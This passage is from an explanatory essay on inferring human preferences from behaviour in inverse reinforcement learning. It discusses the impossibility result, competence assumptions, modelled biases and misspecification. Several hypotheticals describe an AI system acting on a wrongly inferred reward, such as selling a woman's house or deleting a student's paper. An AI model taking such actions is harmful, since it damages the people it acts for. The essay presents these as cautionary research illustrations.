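Other proposals change what the measure applies to. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the zero reward, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs. But an observer could still use the indifferent pair for half of the possible situations and the greedy pair for the other half, then adjust the split until the planner and the reward function are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most of the suggestions they had heard along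 these lines came from a desire to escape the result, not from a principled view of planners and rewards.

Particular bad pairs are easy to exclude. Armstrong reckons that two bits of information would exclude the standard degenerate ones, but slightly altered versions would remain. Excluding those would take more information, until the observer had in effect specified the intended pair by hand. Shah, in his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, cautions that its proof is about Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly carry over to every method that machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he takes it as a sign that those methods would fail too.

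Simplicity becomes more useful once an observer has assumed something about what behaviour means. Armstrong and Mindermann note in their draft that if expressions of shame count as evidence that a person has failed at something they wanted, it is simpler to give those expressions roughly the same meaning each time than to interpret each one separately. The observer still has to supply the assumption about shame, but can then use Occam's razor to extend it to new cases.

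### Which pair carries the minus signs?

Kokotajlo also objected to the conclusion that Occam's razor can't tell a pair from its negative. Any theory can be rewritten with two reversals that cancel out. He argued that if this makes the razor fail when applied to people, it should make the razor fail everywhere.

Proposition 8 counts two pairs as comparable if their complexities differ by no more than c bits, but a few bits can matter a great deal. If a double negation takes 10 bits, the negative of the intended pair is about 1,000 times less probable than the intended pair. An AI system that accepted those odds would give the man his lunch, so on this view Occam's razor does settle the sign.

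But the programming language determines which of the two pairs needs the extra 10 bits. Some languages might be designed around rewards, with a built-in search that finds the highest number and numbers that stand for good things such as being fed. A program for the man would then search for the option with the most food. In such a language, the intended pair needs no minus signs and its negative needs two.

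Other languages might be designed around costs, as control problems usually are. Their built-in search finds the lowest number, which measures something like hunger, effort or delay. A program for the man now searches for the option with the least hunger. It is just as short and generates the same lunches. But if an observer treats the numbers in this program as the man's reward function, hunger becomes what he wants, and his planner always picks the lowest reward. This anti-rational pair needs no minus signs. To get the intended pair, the observer has to insert one into the planner and another into the reward function, so the odds of 1,000 to 1 now favor the anti-rational pair.

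One can treat the numbers in the second program as quantities to minimise, like the route planner's travel times, and call their negative the man's reward. This gives the right answer for his lunch, but it assumes that people want whatever their behaviour tends to increase. That assumption doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity, since both programs are the same length.

Physics also involves a choice of sign, but a harmless one. By convention, electrons have a negative charge and protons a positive one. Swapping the signs of all charges would not change any prediction, because the force between two charges depends on their product and the two minus signs cancel. Occam's razor is no better at choosing the sign for electrons than for people, but physicists don't need it to choose. An AI system that acts for the man does need the correct sign, because it will maximise the reward function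 without the planner whose minus sign cancelled the one in the reward function. This difference is a good answer to Kokotajlo's objection.

A preference for simplicity is better at excluding partial reversals. If a man can be read as rational or anti-rational in each of ten domains of his life, there are 1,024 possible readings, and all but two treat some domains differently from others. A program needs extra bits to list the exceptions, whether its language describes rewards or costs, so a reading in which he is rational at lunch and anti-rational in the evening takes a longer program in both languages. The two remaining readings are that he pursues his goals everywhere and that he works against them everywhere. To choose between them, an observer needs an assumption about which is more typical of people.

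## Whether assuming people are fairly competent is enough

The obvious assumption is that people tend to get what they want. They needn't be rational, as long as they do better than they would by acting at random. Readers of Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* thought that this and a few similar constraints would rule out absurd interpretations of what people want, and they debated this with him and Rohin Shah in the comments.

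### Better than chance

To apply the assumption, an observer compares the total reward from following a person's policy π with the total from choosing every action at random:

$$A(R) = V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\text{rand}}$$

Under the better-than-chance assumption, A(R) is positive for the person's real reward function. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of both totals, so

$$A(-R) = -A(R)$$

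Of any reward function and its negative, exactly one passes, unless both score zero. This settles the choice that Occam's razor left open. It also rejects the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than chance. But half of all reward functions still pass, and the intended one isn't always the best of them. These are the scores for the man who eats lunch and watches television when exercise would have been better for him:

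| Reward function | What he earns | What random choices earn | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward for following his policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Intended reward with the evening reversed | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative of the intended reward | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Negative of the reward for following his policy | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The last three reward functions fail, as they should. But two wrong ones pass by a wider margin than the intended one, because his evening on the sofa counts as a success under them. Requiring people to be "much better than random", as one reader wanted, makes this worse. If the margin had to be at least 0.5, the observer would reject the intended reward function and keep both wrong ones.

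The same reader wanted the planner to be quick to compute, expecting that a fully rational planner would be slow if every bias were treated as a goal. That is true of some such planners, but when the reward is for following one's own policy, planning is easy because the planner only has to copy the policy. The reader also suggested that the reward function should be simple, which is more promising because a reward for following a policy is about as complicated as the policy itself.

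### The knife and the sandwich

Another critic described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves in the gut. Of the compatible pairs that Armstrong lists, two have reward functions under which the critic wanted the stabbing, and one has a reward function under which the critic was indifferent. The critic thought this one act was reason enough to discard all three, along with many other harmful or useless reward functions. More tests of the same kind would rule out more. Some harmful reward functions would remain, but they would make up a much smaller share of those left.

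Armstrong agreed that the absurd pairs on his list are easy to exclude, because rejecting a particular reward function takes at most one bit of information. It is enough to say that humans have preferences, that they are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, and that an apparent preference is genuine. But many of the remaining reward functions are simpler than the intended one, R(0), and he thought that excluding them all with clear examples amounted to "hand-crafting R(0) in totality".

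The critic wasn't persuaded, and asked why a reward function learned from a reasonable amount of data shouldn't generalise to new cases. The critic considered a simple statistic computed over a large data set to be one constraint, however many examples go into it. The critic also pointed out that an AI system needs only the reward function, so a complicated planner might not matter if the reward is fairly simple, and that some uncertainty about the reward was there from the start because nobody knows a person's full policy.

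Armstrong tried to find common ground by proposing that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions but are not enough to get a safe one. The critic called the first claim trivial and rejected the second, saying that to conclude the problem must be very hard because Occam's razor fails was like trying zero in an equation and giving up when it isn't a solution. Armstrong answered that he wanted to make IRL work, not abandon it, but that the constraints would look trickier the more explicitly the critic wrote them down.

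The knife example rules out the negative reward functions. It doesn't rule out the reward for following one's own policy, and more observations in the kitchen wouldn't either.

The example also depends on what we already know about people. An observer with only the policy sees that the critic and the man on the sofa each had two available actions and took one. We treat choosing the sandwich as good evidence that a person dislikes being stabbed, and choosing television as poor evidence that a person dislikes exercise, because we know that people often skip exercise they would have been glad of and almost never want to be stabbed.

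### A score with four terms

When Armstrong asked for explicit constraints, the critic offered a scoring rule. It needs a data set of human behaviour with positive examples, such as "I made a sandwich", and negative ones, such as "I didn't stab myself". Each example consists of a state, an action and a mark for whether the person took it. A planner and reward function then get the score

$$w_1\,M(p(R)) + w_2\Big[\sum_{\text{pos}} R(s,a) - \sum_{\text{neg}} R(s,a)\Big] - w_3\,C(p) - w_4\,C(R)$$

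Here M is the number of examples the pair predicts correctly, C measures complexity, and each w is a weight. The critic would make w₁ and w₄ large and the other two small, because the main danger is a reward function that fits the data too closely. A machine learning algorithm would then search for the pair with the highest score.

All compatible pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, so M can't distinguish between them. The sum in brackets is the better-than-chance assumption in another form. If the negative examples are the options the man turned down, the sum is 0.4 for the intended reward and 2 for the reward for following his policy, each exactly twice that reward's margin over chance. The sum does help against the negated rewards.

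The complexity terms are less helpful. When w₄ is large and w₃ is small, they favour the indifferent planner and its zero reward. The sum grows with more examples but C(R) doesn't, so eventually some short, crude reward function, such as one that rewards avoiding injury, scores higher than the zero reward. The rule also needs a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise multiplying them all by a thousand would raise the score while adding almost no complexity.

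The critic admitted that it isn't clear how to pick the negative examples, but expected the obvious ways to be fine. One obvious way is to use everything the person could have done but didn't. Exercise then becomes a negative example for the man on the sofa, and reward functions under which he dislikes it score better. To keep exercise off the list, somebody has to suspect that skipping it was a mistake. This supports Armstrong's complaint about writing the answer by hand, though the work may be lighter than he suggests, because whoever compiles the list can leave out doubtful cases without deciding whether they were mistakes.

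### Twenty-one domains

Counting the possible readings of a person's behavior helps show how far each side is right. Suppose a man's life divides into 21 domains, such as food, money, friendship and sleep, and in each one we can read him as pursuing his goals or as defeating them. That gives 2²¹ readings. The last column gives the average number of reversed domains, those where he is read as defeating his goals, if all the remaining readings are equally likely.

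| What the observer assumes | Readings left | Average number reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,097,152 | 10.5 |
| He pursues his goals in one named domain | 1,048,576 | 10 |
| He pursues his goals in most domains | 1,048,576 | 8.6 |
| He pursues his goals in at least 19 domains | 232 | 1.9 |

If bodily safety is one of the domains, the knife example settles only that domain and leaves the other 20 open. The assumption that people are right in most domains also supplies exactly one bit, because a reading and its complete reversal can't both satisfy it. So far, Armstrong's complaint that each constraint adds little looks justified.

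The assumption that the man is right in at least 19 of the 21 domains is just as short to state, but it supplies 13 bits of information and excludes all but one reading in 9,000. An AI system that then treated him as competent everywhere would be wrong about at most two domains. The critic is therefore right that a simple constraint can rule out a great many readings.

But the extra 12 bits come from an assumption about how competent the man is, which his behaviour can't support. If he defeats his goals in four domains, the assumption excludes the true reading. The observer also still can't tell where the mistakes are, because 210 of the 232 readings have exactly two reversed domains, and the pair is different in each.

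Dividing his life into more kinds of decision doesn't solve this. With 1,000 kinds, assuming he is right in most of them still supplies only about one of the 1,000 bits needed. Assuming he is right in at least 900 supplies about 535 bits, so the observer still has to get the other 465 by learning which kinds he gets wrong.

Occam's razor could fill that gap. It favours the two readings that treat all the domains alike, and "right in most" then selects the one in which the man pursues his goals everywhere. This is a reasonable default, but it would misread a man who insults the people he most wants to impress as someone who enjoys insulting them. The default should therefore be easy to overturn. Naming one exception among 21 domains takes between 4 and 5 bits, so fairly weak evidence of some other kind would be enough, if an observer had any.

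### Unequal stakes

The count treats every domain as equally important, but whether someone does better than chance depends on total reward. Suppose staying alive is worth 30 to the man and each of the other 20 domains is worth 1, and that he gains that much over chance when he pursues a goal and loses that much when he defeats it. He could then pursue staying alive, defeat his goals in the other 20 domains, and still come out 10 ahead of chance. If he pursued his goals in those 20 but defeated his goal of staying alive, he would come out 10 behind.

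With stakes like these, the assumption implies only that he wants to stay alive. That is useful to know, but it wouldn't help an AI system plan his evenings. The observer can't correct for the stakes, because the reward function they are trying to infer includes how much each domain matters to him.

Shah also asked what would follow if human actions, through effects nobody yet understands, made a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. A(R) would then be negative for what people really want, and an AI system that assumed otherwise would conclude that they prefer the dystopia. This case is harder to dismiss because, as the critic pointed out, people may already be doing something similar by trying to develop AGI, which could turn out unfriendly.

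Whether people do better than chance depends on what counts as acting at random. If everyone moved their muscles at random, they would all die of thirst within days, so people could do worse than that baseline only by causing an outcome worse than human extinction. Choosing at random among the options a person seriously considers is a much harder standard to meet, and a smoker who considers quitting every morning but keeps smoking may fall short of it.

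The easy standard makes Shah's problem rare, but it counts almost anything people bring about on a large scale as one of their goals. Filling landfill sites would count, for example, because people do it far better than they would if they only twitched until they died. It seems better to use the harder standard and apply it only to effects that people can foresee, since they judge the near future better than the distant future. To do this, the observer has to start with a belief about human minds, namely what people can foresee.

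### Money

The reader proposed assuming that people are much better than random at pursuing a simple goal, but soon warned that constraints like this tend to pick out simple instrumental subgoals, which are useful for many different ends. The reader's example was maximising entropy.

Money is a more familiar example. Suppose a woman works hard, negotiates her salary and compares prices because she wants to give her children a good start and see her friends often. A reward function that counts only her bank balance is much simpler than one that describes good friendships. She is also far better than chance at raising her balance, perhaps by a wider margin than at giving her children a good start. The bank balance could therefore easily fit the reader's constraints best, and an AI system that acted on it would sell her house to increase the balance.

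Watching a woman spend her savings on taking her children to the seaside doesn't rule out that she wants only a high bank balance. The constraints must allow for mistakes if they are to fit real people, so an observer can treat the trip as a lapse by someone who is otherwise very good at saving. If the observer forbids mistakes, the trip does show that she wants something else, but the observer must then also conclude that a forgetful typist who keeps resetting passwords loves doing so.

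### Asking several people the same question

Better than chance is a weak assumption about one person, but it works well for a crowd. In crowdsourcing, how often the workers agree with each other reveals how accurate they are, apart from the possibility that all of them are reversed. Let a worker's skill a be twice their accuracy minus 1, so that perfect workers have a skill of 1 and coin tossers have 0. If workers err independently, and are as accurate on questions with the answer "yes" as on those with "no", two of them agree with probability

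$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. The products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's skill:

$$a_{\text{Ann}}^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

Her skill is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. The three workers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time if it is 0.8, and 10%, 20% and 30% of the time if it is −0.8. Only these two possibilities remain, and the assumption that workers are better than chance on average rules out the second.

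A single question with a known answer would do nearly the same. If all three answer it correctly, the odds in favour of the competent reading rise by a factor of 84, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 is 84 times 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3. The knife example would be equally strong evidence if there were only one sign to determine for people.

The method works because the workers answer the same questions, which links their signs. The man's 21 domains have nothing comparable. His skill at feeding himself says little about his skill at friendship unless the two involve some of the same outcomes, so each domain may need its own known answer. Adding other people doesn't solve this, because they want different things, and three people who choose different lunches may all have chosen well.

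The formula also relies on workers making independent errors. It infers skill from agreement, so it overrates workers who share a mistake. If a hundred shoppers all bid too much for a keyboard after thinking of a high number, the formula would rate them as good judges of what the keyboard is worth to them.

### Starting from an obvious preference

Economists have long measured how well off people are by what they choose, assuming they choose rationally. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that this method has always relied on further assumptions that choices can't confirm, and that dropping the assumption of perfect rationality can improve it.

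Their most extreme example is a woman who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. She values this death only if she can't avoid it, so when she can choose cake instead, she does. Letting her choose which options to have wouldn't reveal this preference, because that would also give her a way to avoid death. She always makes the best choice available to her, so even assuming that she is perfectly competent can't rule out this interpretation of her preferences. An AI system that accepted it would take away the cake to leave death as her only option.

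Kőszegi and Rabin would use common sense to rule this out, but other cases are harder. Someone who always shares when she can may be glad of the opportunity, or she may share only to avoid feeling guilty and be happier if she never had the chance.

To infer the preferences of people who make mistakes, Kőszegi and Rabin start where a preference is obvious, work out the mistake there, and then use it to interpret choices where the preference is unclear. In their example, a woman bets on a coin. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. Before any flips, she takes whichever bet's two payouts add up to more. If we assume that she wants money and cares about the average payout, she must think the chance of tails is more than 54% after three heads. She has the gambler's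 fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is due.

Now she bets for fruit. After three heads, she expects tails, and she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Given what she expects, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she evidently likes oranges more. An observer who thought she knew the coin was fair would instead have to conclude that she wants less fruit. After three tails, she again prefers the bet that pays four oranges on the result she expects, which is now heads. Her choices reveal that she prefers oranges, even though the bets she rejects would serve that preference better.

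This approach also settles the sign. Suppose she wants money but always picks the bet she considers worse. Her two choices before any flips would then require her to give tails a probability both below 46% and above 54%, so an anti-rational planner doesn't fit. That planner does fit if she hates money. Assuming that people want money therefore rules out the anti-rational planner here, just as assuming that they are competent would. It is also easier to defend, because it concerns one familiar preference instead of everything a person does.

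The observer still has to assume that she makes the same mistake about fruit as about money. That assumption seems safe for a belief about coins, but it would be much riskier to assume that someone who handles money well also handles friendships well.

One can always explain her bets without assuming she made a mistake, for instance by saying that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that such explanations can match any behaviour, but they prefer the gambler's fallacy because it predicts choices in advance. Their *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) makes the same argument with a man who, after six heads, arranges to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and does the opposite after six tails. If he has the gambler's fallacy, he likes blueberries more, because he assigns them to the outcome he thinks is more likely. A taste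 for betting money on a change would not explain his choice of berries.

An observer can detect some mistakes without knowing what anything is worth. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues, who asked people addicted to heroin how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute, buprenorphine. Participants who had recently had a dose valued the same future dose significantly less than those who were going without. Present cravings shouldn't change what a later dose is worth, so at least one of the two valuations must be mistaken. Identifying which one requires a view about cravings, and Kőszegi and Rabin think people underestimate them when they aren't having them.

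### How many policies would do as well?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, thinks that behaviour can reveal goals. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, she describes her position as the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann's. She proposes asking how hard it would be to match the agent's success at a given goal by luck.

*PreDCA*, a summary of the alignment protocol in which she uses this idea, gives the formula. For an agent with policy π and a possible goal U,

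$$g(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\,\big]$$

where π′ is a random policy. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, g is 10 bits. The summary's gloss describes this probability as the chance that a random policy does worse, but that would give the best agents the lowest scores, so the formula must be the correct version. The probability that the agent has goal U is then proportional to

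$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}[\,U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\,]} = 2^{\,g(U) - K(U)}$$

A goal's score rises by one bit with each halving of the share of random policies that do at least as well at it as the agent does, and falls by one bit for each bit in the goal's description. Without this penalty, a table could be credited with the goal of being exactly the table it is, which it achieves extremely well. Describing that goal takes so many bits that it isn't plausible.

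The man with two decisions a day has only four possible policies. Two of them do at least as well as he does by the intended reward, so g is 1. Only his own policy does that well under the reward for following his policy or under the reading that reverses his evenings, so g is 2 for both. It is 0 for the zero reward and for the negative of the reward for following his policy, and 0.4 for the negative of the intended reward. As with the margin over chance, two wrong rewards score higher than the intended one, and the penalty for complexity has to offset the difference.

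Whether it can depends on what a random policy is. Suppose all policies are equally likely and a woman makes n yes-or-no decisions in her life. Only her own policy follows her policy perfectly, so that goal has a g of n and a score of about n − K(π). Take any other goal U, and let m be the number of policies that serve it at least as well as hers does. Its score is n − log₂(m) − K(U). But one way to describe her policy is to state U and then give the policy's place in a ranking of those m. This takes about K(U) + log₂(m) bits, and the shortest description of her policy can't be longer, so

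$$n - \log_2 m - K(U) \;\leq\; n - K(\pi)$$

up to a small error. No goal can beat the reward for following her own policy by more than a small margin. This is much the same problem as in Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7, and it arises for much the same reason.

Counting computing time changes the result. A commenter on Kosoy's agenda worried that her measure might give low scores to strongly goal-directed programs, because one that explicitly searches for the best action can be very short. Kosoy agreed this was important. She regards the version based on Kolmogorov complexity as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computation as well as length. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation is short, but it would never finish a game. If random policies have to be fast as well as short, matching a champion takes a long program, while the goal "win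 at chess" remains short.

Suppose, then, that bits measure length and computing time together, and that short, fast policies are more probable. The value of g is roughly the size of the cheapest policy that serves the goal as well as the woman does. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits in the cheapest policy that serves it as well | Score |
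|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 50,000 | 700,000 | 650,000 |
| Following her own policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative of the intended goal | 50,000 | 0 | −50,000 |
| Negative of following her own policy | 1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| A high bank balance | 1,000 | 660,000 | 659,000 |

The intended goal now scores far better than the degenerate ones. A reward function that rewards her for following her own policy gains nothing, because it takes as many bits to state as the policy it explains. The negative goals score badly because doing nothing would satisfy them at least as well as everything she does in her life. None of the constraints in Armstrong's comments separates the intended goal from the degenerate ones this well.

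The bank balance still wins, but only because of the numbers, which aren't far-fetched. Earning a good living takes many of the same abilities as bringing up children and keeping friends, and the bank-balance goal is much shorter to state. Restricting the candidates would help. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts a method from IRL into a related measure that can score behaviour against a known utility function, a class of candidates or a set of variables, but somebody has to decide which candidates to include.

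Kosoy's score also doesn't show that behaviour is enough by itself. Its only data is behaviour, but it assumes competence by making a goal more probable the better the agent serves it. Without that assumption, the negative goals would be plausible candidates again. Kosoy adds a way to state the assumption so that it excludes the reward for following one's own policy as well as the anti-rational readings.

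Even a perfect agent's behaviour wouldn't completely reveal its goal. Kosoy had conjectured that behaviour that scores highly enough determines the utility function. A reader asked about an AI that plays Go, whose winning strategy should stay the same if some weird position had a utility of −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", since one can change the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes, and she suggested ways to repair it. When the agent is a person, those untaken actions matter because an AI system acting on that person's behalf could take them.

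Kosoy's protocol also puts an upper limit on competence when it searches for the user. It accepts only agents whose g lies in the range expected of a human, mainly to avoid mistaking a superintelligence for the user. A similar limit might help with reward functions. If nobody is perfect, a reward function that implies someone has never made a mistake is suspicious, so the limit would exclude the reward for following one's own policy. It would not exclude slightly altered versions that count a few randomly chosen actions as mistakes. Excluding those requires knowing what kinds of mistakes people make, as well as how many.

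## Rationality assumptions in reward-learning algorithms, and what wrong ones cost

Most reward-learning algorithms assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means their mistakes are random and average out as the data grows. These algorithms therefore can't distinguish a mistake that someone makes consistently from a preference.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose another smoker who wants to quit gives in on nine days out of ten. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 can reproduce this only if smoking is worth about 2.2 more to her than abstaining, since e^2.2 is about 9. That estimate is uncertain after ten days of data but precise after ten years. The model then forecasts her smoking very well, but an AI system that acted on it would keep her supplied with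 cigarettes even though she wants to quit.

### Models with named biases

Evans and colleagues gave their algorithm two specific kinds of error to look for, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of anything d days away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $100 today counts for 100 and $110 tomorrow for only 55, so he takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they count for 3.23 and 3.44, so he plans to wait for the $110. When the 30 days are up, he changes his mind.

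This happens to the simulated diners in the study, which Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The algorithm can infer that she values the café more than a doughnut, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped at the shop. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

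In another test, an agent went to the doughnut shop on two walks and took the roundabout route to the café on a third. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, because it chose them more often. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) also thought the agent preferred the café. Random guessing could easily produce that result, but it does suggest that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they prefer. However, it is evidence about how people interpret each other, and their interpretations may differ from what the person wants. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

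A single walk is even more ambiguous. When 71 people each saw one walk without background and wrote an explanation, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Alice might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

### Biased people can reveal more

A bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer, provided the algorithm has the right model of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, demonstrated this by starting from the standard equation for perfect planning, which computes the value V of each state from the states that might follow it:

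$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and r is the reward for that step. The discount γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. A planner is short-sighted if its γ is too small, optimistic if it inflates the probability of good outcomes, and loss-averse if it magnifies the losses in r. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann choice makes its actions noisy.

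In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two other cars however much she likes speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that preference from her driving. A driver who plans three steps ahead does the same unless she cares a lot about speed, in which case she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about one bit of information, equivalent to halving the list of four possible reward functions, while the far-sighted driver's supplied less than a hundredth of a bit.

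Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. Suppose one woman values two cafés at 2 and 1, and another values them at 1.5 and 1. If both always choose the better café, nobody can tell from their choices which woman prefers it more strongly. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first woman chooses the better café 73% of the time and the second woman chooses it 62% of the time. In small, randomly generated worlds, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tried except loss aversion had some setting at which a biased person's choices revealed more about their preferences than a perfectly rational person's did.

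However, the algorithm benefits from the person's bias only if it knows what the bias is. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality but the simulated person had a systematic bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. The random worlds had 64 candidate reward functions, so an algorithm that had seen no behaviour would give the true one a probability of 1 in 64. An algorithm that misinterpreted the behaviour might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000.

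In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than the Boltzmann assumption, as did a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues had good reason to simulate people in these experiments. To check an inferred reward function against a real person's, an experimenter would first have to find out what that person wants. Any method of doing that relies on assumptions about the person's biases, and the experiment wouldn't reveal whether those assumptions were wrong.

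### Learning the planner from data

An algorithm that looks for particular biases can still settle on the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An algorithm that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI system acting on this inference might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

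Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that this is impossible without further assumptions, and tried to make as few as they could.

Their Assumption 1 is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. In their experiments, one planner has to account for a person's behaviour in thousands of mazes. A planner that only returns the observed policy would have to store a separate policy for each maze, which makes it hard to use because the method favours simple planners. But the assumption doesn't exclude the negative of the intended planner-reward pair, which fits just as well in every maze.

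They tried two alternative assumptions to exclude that pair. Assumption 2a is that the person is close to optimal. Assumption 2b is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the mazes, and can work out from those how the person plans. Kőszegi and Rabin's inference about the woman who bets on fruit works much like 2b, but takes her preference for money as known.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It approximates the planning equation by repeatedly passing each square's value to neighbouring squares. Adjusting the network's weights changes how it plans. To infer a reward function, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards on the squares until the network's policy matches the person's.

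Under Assumption 2b, the algorithm trained the planner on 7,000 mazes with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Under Assumption 2a, it first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 mazes with unknown rewards. The planner starts this last step close to optimal and tends to stay nearby, although nothing forces it to.

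The experiment had 12 simulated people. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth, and one planned only a short way ahead. One was overconfident about where each step would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by maximizing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum true reward.

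| What the algorithm assumed | People without noise | People with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Assumptions 1 and 2b (some rewards known) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Assumptions 1 and 2a (near-optimal start) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Assumption 1 only | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard one, as long as the algorithm had Assumption 2a or 2b. Without either assumption, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. They scored 2.6% for each of the 12 people, which suggests that they had little to do with the person.

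Yet the version with only Assumption 1 predicted behaviour best. In mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version with a near-optimal start. Shah and colleagues also tried replacing the network with an exact planner that models a near-optimal person. This method recovered 98% of the optimal agent's reward but predicted only 26% of its moves, perhaps partly because several moves are often equally good. A researcher who chose among these methods by how well they predict behaviour would pick the version with only Assumption 1, which recovers almost none of the reward.

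Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias did not make up for the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. For the optimal agent, the learned planners recovered about 87% of the reward, 11 points less than the exact planner. But their full results support learning the bias more strongly than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner recovered an average of 96% for the six people without noise, but only 48% for the six with noise. Its average over all 12 was 72%, which is worse than either learned planner. An exact planner with a better model of noise might have outperformed all of them.

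These results fit the impossibility theorem and suggest that a modest extra assumption can be enough in a simple world. But the assumption still has to be true, and none of the simulated people was anti-rational. Under Assumption 2a, the algorithm would have inferred the reverse of an anti-rational person's preferences. Under Assumption 2b, it could in principle have detected the reversal, because the person would have walked away from the squares they were known to want.

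The method also assumed that rewards depend only on the square, not on the move. This excludes one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate solutions, a reward function that rewards people for whichever move they make. The assumption is natural in a maze, but it would be harder to defend for someone who enjoys dancing, because they value the movement and not where they end up. Shah and colleagues consider Assumption 1 strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

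### Which wrong planners still give the right reward

No model of how people's preferences lead to behaviour will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Researchers therefore need to know which errors in a model are harmless.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard planners. Suppose an algorithm assumes the planner f, but the person's real planner is g. If the person's reward function is R, the algorithm observes the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that satisfies

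$$f(R') = g(R)$$

The error is harmless if every such R′ is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They prove that an error is harmless only if the person behaves as f would after some change t to the reward function that preserves equivalence:

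$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

Assuming the wrong positive β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same. By the stricter standard, this is the only kind of error the Boltzmann assumption tolerates.

Skalse and Abate's results mainly describe what an algorithm would infer from unlimited data. With less data, overestimating β can still make the inferences worse, presumably because the algorithm then treats each mistake as stronger evidence of the person's preferences than it is.

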